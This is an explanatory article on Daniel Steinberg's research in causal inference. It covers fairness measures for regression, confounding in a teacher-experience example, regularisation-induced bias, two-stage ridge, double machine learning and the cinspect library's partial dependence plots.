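# Daniel Steinberg on causal inference for machine learning decisions

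## Predicting an outcome and estimating the effect of a decision

Daniel Steinberg is an Australian machine learning researcher. Part of his work is in causal inference, the branch of statistics that deals with causes and effects. He uses statistical models to estimate what would happen if a government or a school system changed something. Most machine learning models instead learn from past records to predict an outcome, such as a student's test score, from other facts about the student. A school can use good predictions to identify students who will probably score low, but it can't work out from the predictions alone what would raise their scores.

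### Career and fairness research

Steinberg studied engineering and finance at the University of Sydney and finished a doctorate in 2013 at its Australian Centre for Field Robotics. Underwater robots were collecting images of the sea floor far faster than people could label them, and according to his curriculum vitae, his thesis developed models that sort such images without human labels. His staff profile at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, lists research posts at NICTA and at CSIRO's data science arm, Data61, then a post as a principal researcher at Gradient Institute from 2019 to 2023. He now leads CSIRO's Decisions & Statistical Learning team.

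Gradient Institute is a nonprofit research organisation in Sydney. The University of Sydney (2018) announced its creation that December, together with Data61 and the insurer IAG, to research the ethics of AI and develop ethical AI systems. According to its *2025 Impact Report*, the institute sells no AI products and has no shareholders. Steinberg taught and researched algorithmic fairness there until 2022.

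Two of his papers from early 2020 deal with fairness when a model's output is a number, such as a loan size or an insurance premium. For yes-or-no decisions an auditor can count how often each group gets a yes. With a continuous number the auditor has to compare whole probability distributions, which is much harder. Steinberg, Reid and O'Callaghan (2020), in *Fairness Measures for Regression via Probabilistic Classification*, turned the problem around. Write S for the model's prediction and A for membership of a protected group, coded 0 or 1. A criterion called independence requires S to have the same distribution in both groups, so that the ratio P(S | A=1) / P(S | A=0) is always 1. By Bayes' theorem that ratio equals

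P(A=1 | S) P(A=0) / [P(A=0 | S) P(A=1)],

and a classifier that guesses people's group from their predictions can estimate it. If the guesses beat the base rate, the predictions carry information about the group. Two further criteria bring in the true outcome Y. Separation requires S and A to be unrelated among people with the same Y, and sufficiency requires Y and A to be unrelated among people with the same S. In simulated data on 1,000 people, the estimated independence ratio averaged 1.03 when the predictions were fair and 4.49 when the two groups' predictions had different means.

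In *Fast Fair Regression via Efficient Approximations of Mutual Information*, Steinberg, Reid and colleagues (2020) added a related measure to training as a penalty. The penalty's weight determines how much accuracy the user will give up for fairness. They chose a classifier with an exact least-squares solution because the training procedure has to refit it at every step.

Auditors have reason to doubt the ratio measure. Almajed, Tabar and Najafirad (2025), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of the Sensitivity of Density-Ratio Estimation Based Fairness Measurement*, scored 22 prediction models on each of three datasets, changing only the classifier inside the measure. Three simple classifiers ranked the models in much the same order of fairness, with rank correlations of at least 0.87. But the correlations for independence were 0.15, −0.35 and 0.13 when they compared one of the three, ridge,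 with a more flexible classifier that used a polynomial kernel. An auditor's choice of classifier could therefore change which of two models looks fairer. Steinberg and colleagues had already warned that the classifiers must be well calibrated, and that a single person with a near-zero probability in the denominator can dominate the ratio. Almajed and colleagues found that the disagreement grew as the groups moved further apart, and they suspect that the cause is the extreme probabilities classifiers produce in such cases.

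Both 2020 papers begin with the observation that a model trained for maximum accuracy can behave in ways people consider unfair. Steinberg's causal work raises the separate problem that a prediction can be accurate, and fair by all three criteria, but still be the wrong quantity to base a decision on.

### The teacher example

Steinberg and Finnian Lattimore, who was his colleague at Gradient Institute, explain that problem in a blog post for the institute, *Machine learning as a tool for evidence-based policy*. The post is undated. It cites papers from 2018 and is linked from Steinberg's curriculum vitae, which gives publication counts from January 2022, so it most likely appeared between 2019 and early 2022.

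Their example is a school system that wants to know whether teacher experience affects test scores, because the answer could change how it assigns teachers to schools. In its records, students with less experienced teachers have lower scores. But disadvantaged students tend to have both lower scores and less experienced teachers, so the records alone don't show how much of the gap comes from the teachers and how much from family background.

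In standard terms, teacher experience is the treatment (T), the factor a decision-maker could change, and the test score is the outcome (Y). Family background is a confounder (X), meaning that it affects both the treatment and the outcome and distorts the relation between them if an analyst leaves it out.

In an experiment, the school system would assign teachers to students at random. Background could then no longer influence who got which teacher, so any remaining difference in scores would be due to the teachers or to chance. Steinberg and Lattimore remark that such an experiment "sounds expensive and fairly controversial". Other experiments would be unethical or impossible. Regulators acted on smoking and leaded petrol without waiting for experiments, because people already suspected that both did harm. Sometimes an outside event effectively randomizes the treatment, which gives researchers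 a natural experiment. Otherwise they have only observational data, which is collected without random assignment of the treatment.

To use such data an analyst needs a theory of what causes what, and the theory has to come from outside the dataset. In the example a teacher explains in an interview that junior staff have less choice about where they work, often start in disadvantaged areas and move to more advantaged schools later. Education research adds that parents' schooling affects both a family's social position and the children's results. So background influences T and Y alike, and the analyst has to control for it. The simplest way is a regression on both:

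Y = αT + βX + ε

Here α is the causal effect of the treatment, β is the effect of the confounder, and ε is random noise. Only α matters for the decision, but the analyst also estimates β to get α right.

### The same data with two different slopes

Causal inference uses the computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation to distinguish observing a treatment from setting it. A forecaster needs E[Y | T = t], the average outcome among people whose treatment happens to be t. A decision-maker needs E[Y | do(T = t)], the average outcome if someone set the treatment to t for everyone, overriding whatever normally determines it.

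When X contains all the confounders, observational data can supply the do() version:

E[Y | do(T = t)] = Σₓ E[Y | T = t, X = x] P(X = x)

Estimating the effect means comparing students only with others of the same background, then averaging over the backgrounds found in the whole population. An ordinary prediction from T averages the same comparisons, but it is confounded because it weights them by P(X = x | T = t), the distribution of backgrounds among students who actually have such teachers.

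A numerical example illustrates the gap. Let X be family advantage, with mean 0 and variance 1. Let T = 0.8X + noise, where the noise has variance 0.36 so that T also has variance 1. Let Y = 0.2T + X + noise. The noise terms are independent and have mean 0. The true effect α of T on Y is 0.2.

The best straight-line prediction of Y from T alone has a slope equal to the covariance of T and Y divided by the variance of T. The effect of T itself contributes 0.2 to the covariance, and the background that T and Y share contributes 0.8, so the slope is 1.0. Students whose teachers have one more unit of experience do score one unit higher on average, and no other straight line would predict scores better from T. But 0.8 of that unit is there because experienced teachers tend to have advantaged students. If the school system raises T by one unit and leaves families as they are, scores rise by 0.2,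 so the slope is five times the effect of the decision.

Adding X to the regression corrects the coefficient on T from 1.0 to 0.2. Without X, even data on a million students would only estimate the 1.0 more precisely. The 1.0 is also reliable for prediction only until someone acts on it. If the system started assigning teachers at random, X and T would no longer be linked, the slope in the new data would be 0.2, and the old model's forecasts would be wrong too.

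Estimating α from observational data requires two assumptions, which Steinberg and Lattimore state in their technical notes. One, ignorability, means that the analyst has measured all the confounders, so that among students with the same X, nothing else that affects scores also influences which teacher they get. The analyst cannot confirm this from the data. If motivated parents seek out experienced teachers and also help with homework, and the data don't record motivation, the estimate of α will include the effect of the parents' help, and the regression output will not show the error.

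Common support means that similar people appear at every level of the treatment. Some disadvantaged students must be taught by experienced teachers, and some advantaged students by inexperienced ones. In the numerical example, the noise in T provides this overlap. Without it, T would be exactly 0.8X, and every student of a given background would have the same teacher experience. Y would then equal 1.16X plus noise, and no method could determine how much of the 1.16 is due to teacher experience. Analysts can at least partly check common support in the data, which they cannot do for ignorability.

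The regression also needs the right form. If the true relationship is curved and the analyst fits a straight line, α will be wrong even when X is complete. A figure in Gradient Institute's copy of the post shows why this matters for policy. A straight line makes an extra year of experience worth the same for every teacher. In the curved version, inexperienced teachers gain the most, so the system would get more overall by raising experience at the schools with the most beginners.

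### How much accuracy is worth

The statements in Steinberg's work that come closest to saying accuracy is not enough are modest. Near the end of the post, Steinberg and Lattimore write that classical methods are still the appropriate tools for causal estimates in many settings, "even if machine learning can do better in prediction". The developers of *Causal Inspection*, Gradient Institute's software for reporting causal effects, are more direct in its README, where they call the use of machine learning for causal inference "distinct from how machine learning is used for prediction". Steinberg lists the library among the projects he worked on or led, but the README names no author, so the statement should be attributed to the team.

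*Failure of Machine Learning to infer causal effects*, a tutorial in the documentation of the Python library scikit-learn, provides independent support. It simulates 10,000 people for whom a college degree adds exactly 2.0 to the hourly wage. Ability is a confounder because it raises both the chance of getting a degree and the wage. A linear regression that includes ability recovers the true effects and explains 97.5% of the variation in wages among people not used for training. Without ability, the regression still explains 96.8% but overestimates the effect of a degree.

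The tutorial shows the size of the error only in a chart, but the simulation's settings imply it. Graduates average about 0.19 units more ability than non-graduates, and each unit adds 5.0 to wages, so the estimate should be about 3 when the true effect is 2. This error is about half the true effect, yet it lowers accuracy by less than one percentage point, because parents' wages drive most of the variation in this simulation and ability drives very little. Anyone comparing the two models on accuracy would see almost no difference, and in real data, where ability is hard to measure, only the worse model would be available.

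In *Causal scientific explanations from Machine Learning*, the philosopher Buijsman similarly argues that technical results rule out standard machine learning models for this kind of causal inference, and that researchers need models built for the purpose.

Many decisions, however, mainly need a prediction. Steinberg and colleagues mention one in their fairness work, the choice of which tax returns to audit. A tax office already knows what an audit does to a fraudulent return, but it needs an accurate model to predict which returns are fraudulent. Decisions about whom to inspect or which patients to test for a disease are often similar. In these cases, insisting on a causal study would waste time.

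The reply holds as long as the effect of acting is known and is much the same for everyone selected. It is weaker if the tax office audits partly to deter cheating, because the taxpayers most likely to cheat may not be the ones whose behavior an audit would change most. It does not apply to the teacher example, because the school system proposes to change T itself and does not know what effect that would have.

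Prediction is useful even there. Steinberg and Lattimore want to use machine learning to model how the confounders relate to everything else, which is not itself of causal interest, so that the analyst can concentrate on T and Y. They say it can help with both confounding bias and bias from the wrong form of model. However, it can adjust only for confounders that have been measured. There may be hundreds of these, including parents' jobs and education, household income and health, staff morale, and the quality of school leadership. Many of them overlap, so ordinary regression can give a very different α when a few students enter or leave the sample. Steinberg and Lattimore propose regularisation, a penalty on the complexity of the model, which steadies the estimate but can also bias it.

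## How regularisation reduces and causes error in effect estimates

When confounders overlap (multicollinearity), ordinary least squares (OLS), the standard regression without a penalty, can estimate an effect correctly on average but be far from the truth in any one dataset. The penalty that Steinberg and Lattimore propose can greatly reduce the resulting error in α, but it can also bring back the confounders' influence on the estimate.

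### Why OLS becomes unstable

With a single confounder, the variance of the OLS estimate of α is

Var(α̂) = σ² / [n Var(T) (1 − ρ²)],

where σ² is the variance of the noise in Y, n is the number of students and ρ is the correlation between T and X. OLS can learn about α only from the part of T that X does not predict, and that part holds a share 1 − ρ² of the variance of T. At ρ = 0.8 the variance of the estimate is 2.8 times what it would be with no correlation. At ρ = 0.99 it is 50 times as large.

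With many confounders, ρ² becomes the share of T's variance that they jointly explain in the sample. This share rises with every variable added, even a useless one. If an analyst adjusts for 300 variables in data on 500 students, OLS has about 200 students' worth of variation in T left to estimate the effect, so the variance of the estimate is about 2.5 times as large as with a few confounders.

The matrix form shows what a penalty does. Let W be the table of inputs, with one row per student and one column each for T and the confounders. OLS and ridge regression solve

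OLS: (α̂, β̂) = (WᵀW)⁻¹WᵀY
Ridge: (α̂, β̂) = (WᵀW + λI)⁻¹WᵀY

When some columns of W nearly duplicate others, WᵀW is close to having no inverse, and small changes in the data produce large changes in the estimated coefficients. Ridge reduces this sensitivity by adding λ to each diagonal entry of WᵀW. The condition number, the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest, measures the sensitivity. For two standardised variables with a correlation of 0.99, it is 1.99/0.01 = 199. Adding 0.1 to the diagonal (after dividing WᵀW by n) reduces it to 2.09/0.11 = 19.

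The price is bias. The expected squared error of any estimate splits into two parts:

E[(α̂ − α)²] = (E[α̂] − α)² + Var(α̂)

The first part is squared bias, which is zero for OLS if the model is right. Ridge adds some bias but reduces variance, so it has a lower mean squared error than OLS when the variance falls by more than the squared bias rises.

An older remedy is to drop overlapping confounders by hand. In their Gradient Institute post, Steinberg and Lattimore object that this may remove a real confounder and leave the analysis confounded. Dropping variables can also make the result look more certain than it is, because the standard error formula divides by the number of samples minus the number of inputs and doesn't account for the search that removed some of them.

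### The simulation in the post

Steinberg and Lattimore tested the idea on artificial datasets of 500 people, with a true effect of 0.2. They increased the number of confounders from 50 to 300 in eight increments and generated ten random datasets at each setting. They compared OLS, ridge, two-stage ridge and lasso, which penalises the absolute size of the coefficients and can set some to zero. For each method, they measured the error in predicting unseen outcomes separately from the error in α.

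As the number of confounders grew, OLS predicted worse, while the three penalised methods continued to predict well. OLS also tended to have a larger error in α than the penalised methods, although it was the only unbiased method. The post charts and describes these results but doesn't include a table of numbers.

The simulation favours regularisation by design. Its aim, according to the technical notes, was "to create a scenario where regularisation is important". Steinberg and Lattimore generated a few underlying confounders and expanded them into many overlapping ones with a random projection. Each extra column therefore tended to add less information, and a penalty could suppress much of what the columns contained with little loss. All the relationships were linear and the data included every confounder. School records may well look like this, but an analyst can't use the simulation to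 find out whether a particular dataset does. Steinberg includes the condition in the summary on his website, *Causal Inference*, where he writes that regularisation can reduce error "when we have many related confounding factors".

### How a penalty brings confounding back

The teacher example from the previous section shows the opposite result. There, Y = 0.2T + X + noise, T and X each have variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8. Suppose the data are unlimited, so that variance plays no part, and the penalty is 0.1 per sample (λ = 0.1n). The covariance of T with Y is 0.2 + 0.8 = 1.00, and that of X with Y is 0.16 + 1 = 1.16. Ridge then solves

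1.1α̂ + 0.8β̂ = 1.00
0.8α̂ + 1.1β̂ = 1.16

The solution is α̂ = 0.172/0.57 = 0.30 and β̂ = 0.476/0.57 = 0.84. The estimated effect of teacher experience (T) has gone up by half, even though the penalty is meant to shrink coefficients. Ridge shrinks the coefficient on family background from 1 to 0.84, so some of the influence of background is attributed to T, which is correlated with background.

Predictions hardly suffer. The coefficients are off by 0.102 and −0.165, so mean squared prediction error rises by

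0.102² + 0.165² − 2(0.8)(0.102)(0.165) = 0.011.

If the noise in Y has variance 1, that is an increase of about 1%. The two errors nearly cancel in the predictions because T and X move together.

An obvious repair is to stop penalising T, since α is the number the analyst wants. This makes things worse. The first equation becomes α̂ + 0.8β̂ = 1.00, and α̂ rises to 0.172/0.46 = 0.37. Under plain ridge the penalty on α at least pulled the estimate back down a little. With that gone, the bias is

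ρβλ / (1 − ρ² + λ) = 0.8 × 0.1/0.46 = 0.17 (with λ per sample).

It grows with the strength of the confounding and doesn't depend on α, so a treatment with no effect would appear to have an effect of 0.17.

A fixed penalty per sample is artificial when data are unlimited. The post notes that ridge converges to the true α in large samples, which is correct if λ stays fixed while n grows, because the penalty per sample then goes to zero. The penalty of 0.1 per sample represents what an analyst might need in a small dataset with many confounders. In this example, with noise of variance 1, the variance of α̂ is about 2.78/n for OLS and 1.36/n for ridge, while ridge has a squared bias of 0.0104. Ridge therefore has less total error than OLS below roughly 140 students and more above that.

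Hahn, Carvalho and colleagues named this problem regularisation-induced confounding in *Regularization and confounding in linear regression for treatment effect estimation* (2016). It occurs even when the analyst has measured every confounder and the model has the right form. In one simulation with 1,000 observations, 51 possible confounders and a true effect of 0.1, penalising the confounders in the usual way overestimated the effect by 0.048, or nearly half. The 95% intervals contained the true effect in only 35% of the datasets, compared with 96% for OLS. The paper's formula for the bias is printed with a minus sign, but the algebra and the simulations give a plus.

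They found a starker case in US state data on legalised abortion and crime, with 624 observations and 66 control variables. For violent crime, the OLS interval for the effect was −0.171 to −0.090. The penalised regression reversed the sign, giving an interval of 0.079 to 0.301.

Regularisation methods such as ridge introduce some bias by design, but Hahn, Murray and Carvalho (2017) argue in *Bayesian Regression Tree Models for Causal Inference* that the analyst can't control how much, because that depends on the unknown effects of the confounders. They expect the bias to be worst under what they call targeted selection, when people assign treatment according to how they expect someone to do without it. For example, a doctor might give a heart drug to the sickest patients. They simulated this with 250 patients and a true effect of 1. A standard tree-based model had a bias of 0.27, and its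 95% intervals contained the true effect 65% of the time. When they added each patient's estimated probability of treatment as an input, the bias fell to 0.14 and coverage rose to 95%.

Analysts usually choose λ by cross-validation, which tries several penalties and keeps the one that best predicts held-out data. This offers little protection against error in effect estimates, because a difference of 0.011 in prediction error is easy to miss. Pichler and Hartig (2023), in *Can predictive models be used for causal inference?*, simulated 100 features with between 50 and 600 observations and found that the best settings for prediction differed from the best settings for estimating effects. They also found that this difference mattered much less than choosing the right variables to adjust for.

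### Two-stage ridge

Hahn and colleagues' remedy is to rewrite the model before penalising it. Add an equation for how the confounder determines the treatment:

T = γX + V
Y = αT + βX + ε

Here V is the part of T that X does not explain. Subtracting γX from T in the second equation and adding it back in the X term gives

Y = α(T − γX) + (β + αγ)X + ε.

This is the same model, and without penalties it gives exactly the OLS estimate. But α now multiplies only the leftover part of T, which is unrelated to X, so shrinking the coefficient on X no longer pushes the influence of X into α. Hahn and colleagues fit both equations together as a Bayesian model. Two-stage ridge fits them one after the other:

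1. Predict T from X with ridge, and compute the leftover R = T − γ̂X.
2. Regress Y on R and X, penalising the coefficient on X but not the coefficient on R, which is α̂.

Gradient Institute released code for this method and for the simulation as a package called twostageridge.

In the teacher example, the first stage gives γ̂ = 0.8/1.1 = 0.727. The leftover R has variance 0.365 and a covariance of 0.156 with Y. It still has a covariance of 0.073 with X, because the penalty made the first stage remove slightly too little. The second stage solves

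0.365α̂ + 0.073δ̂ = 0.156
0.073α̂ + 1.1δ̂ = 1.16,

where δ̂ is the coefficient on X. The result is α̂ = 0.22.

| Method (penalty 0.1 per sample) | Estimate of α (true value 0.20) | Rise in squared prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| OLS, no penalty | 0.20 | 0 |
| Ridge | 0.30 | 0.011 |
| Ridge with T unpenalised | 0.37 | 0.017 |
| Two-stage ridge | 0.22 | 0.011 |

Ridge and two-stage ridge predict equally well to three decimal places, but the error in α is about five times larger for ridge. An analyst therefore couldn't tell from any test of predictive accuracy which method estimates α better.

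Two-stage ridge improves on OLS when there are many confounders relative to the amount of data. With only one confounder, its variance is almost the same as that of OLS. Hahn and colleagues simulated 30 candidate confounders that explained 90% of the variance in T, only some of which mattered. With 50 observations, the mean squared error was 0.080 for their method, 0.140 for OLS and 0.330 for the usual penalised regression. With 100 observations, their method's advantage over OLS was smaller (0.029 against 0.035). At that sample size, it did about as well as OLS when all 30 confounders mattered.

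### Double machine learning

Two-stage ridge still assumes straight-line relationships. Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and colleagues (2016), in *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Structural Parameters*, allow the confounders to act in any way that a machine learning model can capture:

Y = αT + g(X) + ε
T = m(X) + V

The functions g and m are unknown and can be curved. One version of the method, the one that relates what is left of Y to what is left of T, works as follows:

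1. Split the students at random into two halves.
2. In the first half, train one model m̂(X) to predict T and another, ℓ̂(X), to predict Y, using only the confounders.
3. In the second half, subtract the predictions to get the leftovers T̃ = T − m̂(X) and Ỹ = Y − ℓ̂(X).
4. Estimate the effect as α̂ = Σ T̃Ỹ / Σ T̃².
5. Swap the halves, repeat, and average the two estimates.

Subtracting twice helps because an error in one model does damage only in combination with an error in the other. Apply steps 2 to 4 to the teacher example, using ridge with the same penalty for both models. The T model is off by 0.073 per unit of X and the Y model by 0.105, so

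α̂ = (0.2 × 0.36 + 0.073 × 0.105) / 0.365 = 0.218.

Halving the penalty cuts the bias from 0.018 to 0.005, but for plain ridge it only cuts the bias from 0.102 to 0.064. In general, if each model's error shrinks faster than n^(−1/4), the product of the two errors shrinks faster than n^(−1/2), the rate of ordinary sampling error. The bias then becomes negligible in large samples, and the usual confidence intervals are valid. Flexible models can reach such rates under some conditions.

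The split deals with a different problem, overfitting. A flexible model trained on a student's own score will partly fit the noise in it. Subtracting the prediction then removes some of that noise along with the influence of background, which distorts what is left. A model trained on other students can't have fitted that student's noise. Chernozhukov and colleagues built an artificial case in which using the full sample for both steps biased the estimate badly and splitting removed the bias. *A scalable Bayesian double machine learning framework* (2025) replicated the effect and found that splitting the data in two also removed the bias from a Bayesian version. Swapping the halves, known as cross-fitting, makes use of all the data. Researchers now often use more than two parts. The applied economics paper *Price Cap vs. Per-Unit Subsidies* (2026), for example, divides its sample into K parts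 and predicts each part from models trained on the rest.

Double machine learning is now a standard tool with packages in Stata, R and Python, but its results can depend on choices that theory doesn't determine. In *An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning*, Ahrens, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2025) re-examined a study of how pay affects the time it takes to fill jobs on an online platform, where the confounders include the text of the job description. Reasonable machine learning models gave estimates different enough to change the economic conclusion. They recommend comparing several models and checking how much the estimates vary with the random split. They also stress that the method does not replace the causal assumptions, so a confounder missing from X biases α̂ as it does in OLS.

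Pay, like teacher experience, is a continuous treatment. Steinberg and Lattimore wrote in a technical note that, as far as they knew, there was "not much research" on matching, propensity or doubly robust methods for continuous treatments. These methods rely less on a correct model of the outcome. Gradient Institute's news page dates the post to 23 July 2021, and the remark no longer holds. The post's reading list already contained part of the answer, because Chernozhukov and colleagues' partially linear model accepts a continuous T. The Stata package ddml (Ahrens, Hansen and colleagues, 2023) also restricts only its interactive models to binary treatments. But the partially linear model assumes that each unit of T has the same effect, so it would miss the pattern in which inexperienced teachers gain the most.

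Newer methods drop that restriction. Chen, Zhang and Cui (2026), in *Double Machine Learning of Continuous Treatment Effects with Additive Instrumental Variables*, estimate the average outcome at every level of treatment. Their method allows for unmeasured confounders, provided the analyst has an instrument, a variable that affects the outcome only by changing the treatment. *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Continuous Treatment Effects in Panel Data with Endogeneity* (2026) estimates the average effect of a small change in treatment from repeated observations of the same people. It applies the method to ECLS-K, a study that follows American children from kindergarten.

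### Can a penalty counter hidden confounding?

So far every penalty has either reduced variance or added bias. In *Causal Regularization*, Janzing (2019) argues that a penalty can also reduce the bias from unmeasured confounders, even with unlimited data. He considers many treatments at once, with hidden causes that affect both the treatments and the outcome. The regression coefficients are then the true effects plus a confounding term. If that term points in a random direction relative to the true effects, it usually makes the coefficients too large overall, and shrinking them brings them closer to the truth. Overfitting inflates coefficients in the same way, so the same penalty can help with both.

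In the teacher example, regressing Y on T without data on family background gives 1.0. Ridge with a penalty of 4 per sample gives 1.0/(1 + 4) = 0.20, which is the true effect. But nobody could have picked 4 without knowing that confounding made up 0.8 of the 1.0. Cross-validation would choose a penalty near zero, because the held-out students have the same hidden confounding as the others.

Janzing instead estimates the strength of confounding from the direction of the coefficients, assuming that hidden causes affect the treatments and the outcome through random, unrelated weights. He tested this on simulated data with 30 treatments and 1,000 samples, counting a case as a success if the error was clearly lower than with either unpenalised regression or setting every effect to zero. Ridge regression succeeded in 69% of cases when the penalty came from his method and in 8% when it came from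 cross-validation. In an experiment with a webcam and a light sensor, where he knew the true effects, his method clearly improved the estimates in 3 of 12 cases and made none worse.

The argument depends mostly on the assumption about direction. In *Interpolation and Regularization for Causal Learning*, Vankadara, Rendsburg and colleagues (2022) proved for a linear model that when this assumption holds and there is some confounding, the best penalty for estimating effects is always larger than the best penalty for prediction. When the assumption fails, the best penalty for estimating effects can be smaller, or even negative. Suppose a hidden cause masked half the benefit of experienced teachers, so the regression gave 0.1 instead of the true 0.2. Any shrinkage would then make the estimate worse.

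Janzing asks readers not to quote his result without its strong assumptions, and he does not claim to have solved hidden confounding. His method also doesn't fit Steinberg and Lattimore's question well, because it needs many treatments to infer the confounding from the pattern across their coefficients. A school system studying the effect of teacher experience has only one treatment.

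## Reporting effects with the cinspect library

Ridge regression, two-stage ridge and the partially linear form of double machine learning all report the effect of a treatment as one number, α. More flexible models, such as neural networks and large collections of decision trees, have no single number for the effect. Cook, Modig and Palmer note in *Explaining Machine Learning by Bootstrapping Partial Marginal Effects and Shapley Values* (2024) that a deep neural network may have thousands of parameters related to a single input. An analyst can predict test scores with such a model, but needs another step to find out what it implies about changing T.

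Gradient Institute wrote the Python library Causal Inspection, or cinspect, for this step. According to Steinberg's curriculum vitae, the institute's school studies had hundreds of confounders and non-linear interactions, and reporting the effects required new methods and software. The plots themselves come largely from earlier papers, which the developers credit in the library's README. There, Gradient Institute divides a causal study into three steps:

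1. Draw the assumptions about what causes what as a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. Then check that the effect is identifiable, meaning that the data and the assumptions are enough to determine it. Analysts do this with the do-calculus, Pearl's rules for replacing do() expressions with quantities that ordinary data can supply.
2. Fit an estimator, such as a machine learning model, to the data.
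3. Intervene on the fitted model by setting the treatment to chosen values, and measure or plot how the predictions change.

cinspect is mainly for the third step. The calculation runs whether or not anyone has done the first, so a user can get a tidy curve with an interval around it for an effect that the data cannot identify.

### Partial dependence

The curve comes from the adjustment formula for E[Y | do(T = t)], which averages E[Y | T = t, X = x] over the values of X in the whole population. Two substitutions turn this into something a computer can calculate. The model's prediction f(x, t) replaces E[Y | T = t, X = x]. The n people in the data replace the population, so each person's xᵢ gets a weight of 1/n. The result is

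PD(t) = (1/n) Σᵢ f(xᵢ, t),

the partial dependence of the model on T. The analyst sets T to t for everyone in the data, leaves their other values alone and averages the predictions. Repeating this over a range of t gives a curve.

Suppose the model is f(x, t) = 10x + 2t + xt and the data contain three people, with x = 0, 1 and 2.

| x | Prediction at t = 0 | Prediction at t = 1 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
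| 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 10 | 13 | 3 |
| 2 | 20 | 24 | 4 |
| Average | 10 | 13 | 3 |

The average prediction rises from 10 to 13, so the estimated average treatment effect is 3. Comparing observed outcomes could give a very different answer. If only the person with x = 2 had received the treatment, and outcomes matched the predictions, the treated average would be 24 and the untreated average 5, a difference of 19.

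For a linear model f = αt + βx, PD(t) is αt plus a constant, so the curve shows nothing beyond its slope, α. Cook and colleagues prove that this slope equals the ordinary regression coefficient, and they propose reporting the slope for other models too, as a coefficient that can change with t. In the curved version of the teacher example, the slope would be large at low T and smaller at higher T.

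### When the curve shows a causal effect

The statistician Jerome Friedman proposed partial dependence in 2001 as a way to look inside black-box models, not as a causal method. Zhao and Hastie (2019), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, pointed out that its formula is the same as Pearl's adjustment formula. The curve estimates the causal effect if f is close to the true average of Y given T and X, and if X satisfies the back-door criterion:

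- X contains nothing that T affects.
- X blocks every back-door path, meaning every chain of links between T and Y that begins with an arrow into T. Roughly speaking, each such path corresponds to a common cause.

An analyst who puts every available column into the model can easily include a variable that T affects. If experienced teachers improve attendance, and attendance raises scores, a model with attendance in X holds it fixed while T changes and misses that part of the effect. Zhao and Hastie describe an example from data on 506 areas of Boston. Houses further from the city's employment centres were worth more, but with the areas' other characteristics held fixed, a random forest (an average of many decision trees) predicted lower prices further out. They interpret the overall pattern as the total effect of distance, including its effect through things like crime, and the model's curves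 as the direct effect only. On that interpretation, a planner who mistook the direct effect for the total effect would get the sign wrong.

Adding a real confounder to X can also open a new path. Suppose school funding affects both teacher experience and scores. Funding depends on local politics, which also influences where teachers go, and on local wealth, which also influences scores. Adjusting for funding removes the confounding it causes, but among schools with equal funding, politics and wealth become correlated even if they were unrelated before, so the analyst also has to include politics or wealth in X. Zhao and Hastie use a graph with this structure to show why choosing X requires knowledge of the subject.

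Under Zhao and Hastie's assumptions, adjusting for confounders can change an estimated effect a lot. In data on 39,797 news articles, the emotional tone of the title was associated with differences of up to 30% in how often people shared an article. The effect estimated by partial dependence was no more than 10%. Zhao and Hastie treated all the other recorded variables as possible confounders because editors usually settle the title late. They describe the causal assumptions in their examples as subjective judgements, and they recommend using partial dependence plots to suggest hypotheses and then verifying these in a more carefully designed study.

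### The workflow

The main function in the README's example is `bootstrap_model`. The user gives it a model, the data and a list of things to calculate, here the partial dependence on T and the permutation importance of each input. The model is a set of boosted decision trees inside a search over three possible tree depths. The function then works as follows:

1. Draw a random sample of rows from the data, with replacement.
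2. Run the search for the best depth again on this sample and refit the model.
3. Calculate the partial dependence curve and the importances from the refitted model.
4. Repeat, 30 times in the example, and use the spread of the results as a measure of uncertainty.

Repeating the search matters because if the analyst chose the depth once and kept it, the interval would leave out the uncertainty about that choice. The same goes for filling in missing values and other preparation, which users can put into a scikit-learn pipeline so that it reruns in every sample. A pipeline also avoids a mistake that Cook and colleagues warn about, where the data have separate columns for T and T² and partial dependence changes one but not the other. If the pipeline calculates T² from T, they change together.

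With scikit-learn's default of five folds, each search fits 16 models, so 30 repetitions take the computing time of 480 fits. Thirty repetitions are still few for a 95% interval, because its ends depend on the one or two most extreme curves. A large bootstrap sample contains about 63% of the original students, some of them several times. If copies of one student end up in both the training and the test folds, the search will favour models that memorise students, so the analyst should keep all copies in the same fold. The README's sample code also passes the model under an undefined name, so users have to correct the code before it runs.

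In its `interval` mode, cinspect plots the average prediction at each value of T with a confidence interval. The `derivative` mode plots the slope, which is closer to what a school system wants to know, namely how much one more unit of T would add at each starting level. The slope needs some care with boosted trees because their predictions change in steps, so the exact slope is zero almost everywhere. Any estimate from differences between neighbouring points depends on their spacing.

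For a binary treatment, the effect is a single number rather than a curve: the average of f(xᵢ, 1) − f(xᵢ, 0). If the treatment has several categories, the analyst can compare each one with a reference category. Steinberg describes cinspect as a library for effects from S-learners and T-learners. An S-learner is a single model with T among its inputs, as in the examples above. A T-learner fits separate models to the treated and the untreated, then subtracts their predictions for the same person. An S-learner made of penalised trees may hardly use a treatment with a small effect, which pushes the estimate towards zero. A T-learner avoids this problem, but each of its models learns from only part of the data.

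### Errors the plots can miss

Partial dependence can require predictions for people unlike anyone in the data. In the teacher example, teacher experience among students with X = −2 averages −1.6 with a standard deviation of 0.6. Calculating PD(2) means predicting these students' scores at T = 2, six standard deviations above their average. A linear model extends its line to that point, and a tree model reuses a value it learned from other students. The bootstrap interval may stay narrow there, because every refitted model extrapolates in much the same way.

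scikit-learn's guide *Partial Dependence and Individual Conditional Expectation plots* warns that the method assumes the plotted input is independent of the others, which is often false. Causal use doesn't require independence, because the adjustment formula allows T and X to be correlated as long as there is common support. In practice, this means plotting only the range of T in which students of all backgrounds appear.

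The average can also hide large differences between people. In the three-person example, effects of 2, 3 and 4 average to 3. If half the students gained 3 points and the other half lost 3, the curve would be flat. Zhao and Hastie recommend individual conditional expectation curves alongside the average. These show one line per person, but they reveal only the differences that the model links to measured characteristics.

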